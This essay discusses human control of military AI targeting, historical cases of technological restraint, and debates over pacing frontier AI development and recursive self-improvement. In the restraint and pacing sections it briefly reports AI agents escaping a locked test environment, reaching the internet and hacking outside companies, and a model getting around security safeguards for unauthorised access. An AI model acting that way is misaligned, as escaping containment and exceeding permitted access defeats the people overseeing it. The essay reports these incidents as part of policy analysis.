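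The United States and China, the two strongest powers in AI, have agreed on less than their leaders' remarks suggest. In November 2024 both stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, notes that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

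Even a written version of Bessent's sentence would leave most of the problem open. It covers military decisions in general, not just nuclear weapons, but "involved" could describe a general who studies each attack or a lieutenant who clicks through a list. China's earlier position shows how much depends on definitions. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but few armies would want a weapon that met its definition, which required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

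### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 showed how much a system can do while people keep the final decision. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven uses AI to help staff find and choose targets but does not fire weapons.

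One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The causes are in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published by Outlook India in September, reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

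If a person did approve that strike, it would not have broken the Red Cross's proposed ban, which covers only weapons that apply force without human intervention. It also would not have broken Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. Both restrictions apply at the last step, where the machine fires, so neither covers an army that keeps a person at that step but gives them no time to think.

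Approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours doesn't prove that the approval was nominal. A single officer working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each target, but armies divide this work. If each target needed half an hour of one person's attention, the list would take 500 hours, and 21 people working at any one time could finish it in a day. A large military has enough people for this. To judge whether approval was nominal, the public would need to know how many people reviewed the list, for how long, and how often they rejected a target, but it doesn't have this information.

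In a 2024 report on Israel's war in Gaza, +972 Magazine cited Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, the system chose people to kill and the approval was nominal. The dignity argument against autonomous drones would apply just as strongly here, because 20 seconds is hardly enough time for an officer to consider a person's death.

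Careful review also matters for accuracy. An army could test whether its reviewers are careful by planting errors, as the benefits office did. For example, it could insert a file in which a barracks has become a clinic and see whether anyone notices before the file reaches a pilot.

More time to review a target doesn't help if the information is old. Staff often prepare target lists long before a war and have months to study each site, but a building they studied three years ago may have changed hands since. An officer who spends half an hour with the old file will reasonably conclude that the building is still military. Approval should therefore expire. An army could require someone to check a site's current use shortly before each strike, and drop the target from that day's list if nobody has. This would slow the attack, and commanders might lose targets that move or give the enemy time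 to recover, which could get their own soldiers killed. But without a fresh check, the person approving the strike may be relying on an outdated description of the site.

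## When should people refuse to build what others may build anyway?

Engineers who supply an army with targeting software can do little about how it checks its targets once they have delivered the system. They have more influence earlier, when they can still refuse to build it. But refusing means giving up a technology's good uses as well as its bad ones, and there are milder forms of restraint. A company that could train a model to find security flaws in software, the earlier example of a skill that helps attackers and defenders alike, has four options:

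| Form of restraint | What the company does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not building | Never trains the model | Defenders go without it, and attackers may get one elsewhere |
| Building without a given capacity | Trains a model that repairs code but can't attack it | Someone may add the missing skill |
| Building but not releasing | Keeps the model in-house | Someone may steal it, or it may do harm during testing |
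| Releasing with limits | Sells access but blocks requests for attacks | Users may get around the blocks |

Campaigners sometimes ask for more than one kind of ban. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a public declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It would also ban any AI system designed so that it can copy or improve itself without human involvement.

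Refusing to build something at all is the only adequate form of refusal if the harm lies in its existence, as many people think is true of a cloned child. It may also be the only form that works if a system can do irreversible damage before release and nobody can remove the dangerous capacity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Limits on customers would not have prevented that.

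Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control a superintelligence that improves itself, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. If both claims are right, people should not build one. But even a proof that perfect control is impossible would not show how large the remaining risk is. People accept small risks of terrible accidents from dams and laboratories, so the argument also needs a reason to think the risk from superintelligence would stay large.

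### Giving bad forecasts more weight

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a general case for restraint in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that earlier ethics dealt mainly with people living at the same time and with effects that soon became visible. Modern technology can change the conditions of life for people who do not exist yet and so cannot object, and our ability to predict its effects has not kept up with our power. Jonas compared the resulting duty to a parent's responsibility for a newborn, which doesn't depend on getting anything in return.

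Hans Jonas concluded that when a project might destroy humanity or what makes life human, people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one, even if the bad one is less likely. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as saying that nobody may gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". He called his method a "heuristics of fear" because people often discover what they value by imagining its loss. His rule is narrower than most versions of the precautionary principle, since it covers only threats to humanity as a whole.

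Jonas thought it acceptable to take an extreme risk to avert a supreme evil, but not to improve a life that is already bearable. One objection is that life without the technology is not bearable for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, refusing to build it would also mean that some people die of diseases it could have cured.

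A rough calculation shows how much the two sides have to disagree about. Suppose that putting off a technology for a year costs 6 million lives, about a tenth of the deaths in the world each year. With 8.3 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by more than

6 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

This is a low threshold, and counting future generations would lower it further. So people who want to delay a technology that might kill everyone can argue from ordinary expected value, without Jonas's rule. They still need evidence that the delay would reduce the risk, because it would only postpone the disaster if nobody used the time to make anything safer.

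Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle applies to Jonas's rule too, since a country that refuses to build a technology may leave itself at the mercy of a careless rival. Jonas's rule is most convincing when one of the options is reasonably safe.

### Joy's proposal and his critics

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. A country needs rare materials and large factories to make a nuclear bomb, and each bomb explodes only once. An engineered germ or a machine that copies itself could spread on its own, and a small group might need little more than knowledge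 to make one, so restrictions on use would come too late.

He took encouragement from the United States' decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, and from the 1972 treaty banning them. The precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. But the United States lost little by keeping its promise, because it had other ways to deter an attack. Giving up a weapon alone can be sensible even when a rival cheats, provided that the weapon adds little to what a country already has.

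The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up broad areas of technology would lose great benefits and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as building tiny machines only if they cannot copy themselves in the natural environment.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had predicted what technologies would do but left out how societies would respond to them. Public resistance, for example, had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food. Their objection applies well to technologies that spread slowly, but an engineered germ might not give people time to respond.

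Events since 2000 have partly supported Joy's critics. Nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines he feared, and genetic engineering helped produce vaccines against Covid-19 within a year. Joy might have exempted vaccines, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether knowledge will lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The claim that others will build a system anyway is most plausible when many groups have the skill, money and desire to build it, and less plausible when later groups depend on what the first one learns. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Often someone else will still build the system, but later, and the extra time may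 be worth having.

People may keep building a technology after it is no longer true that others will build it anyway. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that it would not. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

Even if the claim is true, it matters who builds the thing. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley suggests how Anthropic might see the race to build powerful AI. Suppose the chance that things go well is 80% if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. Then stopping alone is a bad bet, provided that someone else is certain to carry on. But suppose the chance that someone else builds it is *q*, and count a world in which nobody does as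 having gone well. The chance of a good outcome after a refusal is then

0.6*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.4*q*.

This is higher than 0.8 whenever *q* is below 0.5, so on these figures the company should go ahead only if a rival would probably do so. The figures leave out a drawback of each choice. A world without powerful AI would lack its benefits, and a company that builds it carefully may not stop a careless rival from building it too. Each company also has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one. If five companies each think they are much safer than the other four, at least four of them are wrong.

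A company's claim that its refusal would change little may be true only because every company acts on the same claim. If five companies would each stop if the others did, but each expects the others to continue, all five will carry on, although they could stop together. The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI* suggests that many people may privately think the race is madness but do not want to be the one urging caution while others surge ahead. Even where the claim justifies not stopping alone, it is also a good reason to seek an agreement.

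### Taking part in a wrong

In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job at a laboratory developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only the results count, George should accept. Williams objected that this overlooks a person's special responsibility for what he himself does. Similarly, a thief who takes an unlocked bicycle can't excuse himself by proving that another thief would have taken it five minutes later, because he still took it, even if the owner is no worse off.

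The case for refusing is strongest when the act is wrong in itself or the builder knows what the product is for. An engineer who writes a program to find members of a persecuted minority shares responsibility for their arrest, even if others would have written it. The case is weaker when the product has many good uses and the objection is only to what it might lead to. An engineer who refuses then may avoid personal blame but be replaced by someone less careful who does more harm.

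### Technologies that people held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them, as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

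The pause held partly because it lasted only seven months and ended in rules that let most researchers carry on. The few laboratories that could do the experiments depended heavily on public funding, and many of their leaders knew one another. Also, hardly any industry yet stood to lose money.

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted much longer. In 1995 countries added it to the same convention under which they have since failed to ban autonomous weapons. At the time, a Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale, and the United States was developing similar weapons. The ban forbids countries from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not from building them. Armies gave up little, since they had other ways to disable soldiers and could still use lasers to measure distances or dazzle an enemy temporarily. No army is known to have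 made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal since the ban.

Human reproductive cloning has no worldwide ban, yet nobody is known to have done it. Many countries prohibited it after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Negotiations for a UN treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. For years the technique's risks were also a deterrent. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so trying it with people risked many miscarriages and sick babies. Demand was also low, since most infertile couples had better options.

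Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, so technical difficulty now protects people less than it did. Later that year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar restraint. He announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although many scientists had agreed it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and most researchers continued to hold back. The restraint survived because editing the twins' genes gave him no lasting advantage over anyone who obeyed the rules.

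In all three cases, people gave up fairly little by holding back, and someone who broke the rules could not have gained a permanent lead. Developers of advanced AI believe they would give up a great deal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, talked of a total market worth $30 trillion. If AI could improve itself quickly, a single violation might also give one developer a permanent lead.

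### Letting AI develop its successors

Using AI to build better AI is called recursive self-improvement. AI companies have used models for routine parts of this work for years. The dispute is about how close they should come to the endpoint that Pistillo and colleagues described, where people no longer direct or review the work.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI's capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

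The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, so nobody gave up anything by signing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare in advance to cooperate, because it will be too late to start preparing once they need to cooperate. The letter may also have helped with the problem of companies that would stop only if others did too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

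In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on September 24, civil society groups ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. They object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They propose a common threshold verified by independent bodies, auditors who choose what to test and can publish their findings, and an authority that makes developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only by their own staff. But they don't say where the threshold should be, which is the hardest part to agree on.

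On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

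The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed training with better methods.

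The same model gives more weight to waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a period of 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. These are the estimated delays:

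| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. The total delay is less than the sum of the waiting periods, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm them.

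Under a waiting period, a company that has built a model doesn't release it and also withholds it from its own researchers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests until the period ends. Training could continue meanwhile, since having to stop would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

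Six weeks may still be useful even if danger arrives only three days later, because Anthropic's security staff can use the time to improve their defences before there is a new model to steal. An estimate of when capabilities arrive does not measure that benefit. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check this.

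### The case for going ahead

Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, so it isn't fixed like the odds on a die. He thinks that careful developers can make it very small, that the benefits are enormous, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A careful leading company can also set standards that others copy. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them.

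Another argument for building is that researchers learned about some dangers only because someone built systems that had them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Trying to make AI safe by studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A long pause could also let faster chips and better methods accumulate, so that progress would jump when the pause ended.

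These were good reasons to keep building in 2023, but they are weaker now. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, which suggests that researchers could learn a great deal before anyone builds a stronger one. His argument from influence also gives a reason to stop. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, they probably respond to its speed as well, and he admits that being ahead accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

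Karpf objects to who is setting the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race and he thinks an industry should not police itself. A rule that slowed every company equally might help the leader keep its lead. These concerns are a reason for governments to set the pace, but they don't show that a slower pace would be worse.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects safety to take many years, far more than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei fears that a pause would give the lead to an authoritarian state, while Lifland thinks it would show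 China that the United States is serious.

The measures Amodei proposes may be too weak to provide even the year or two he estimates is needed. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by about four months. Companies could go further without any of them stopping alone if each promised to halt on the condition that named rivals also halted and let evaluators check. None of them could then argue that a rival would take its place. But Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult, so governments might first have to allow such promises.
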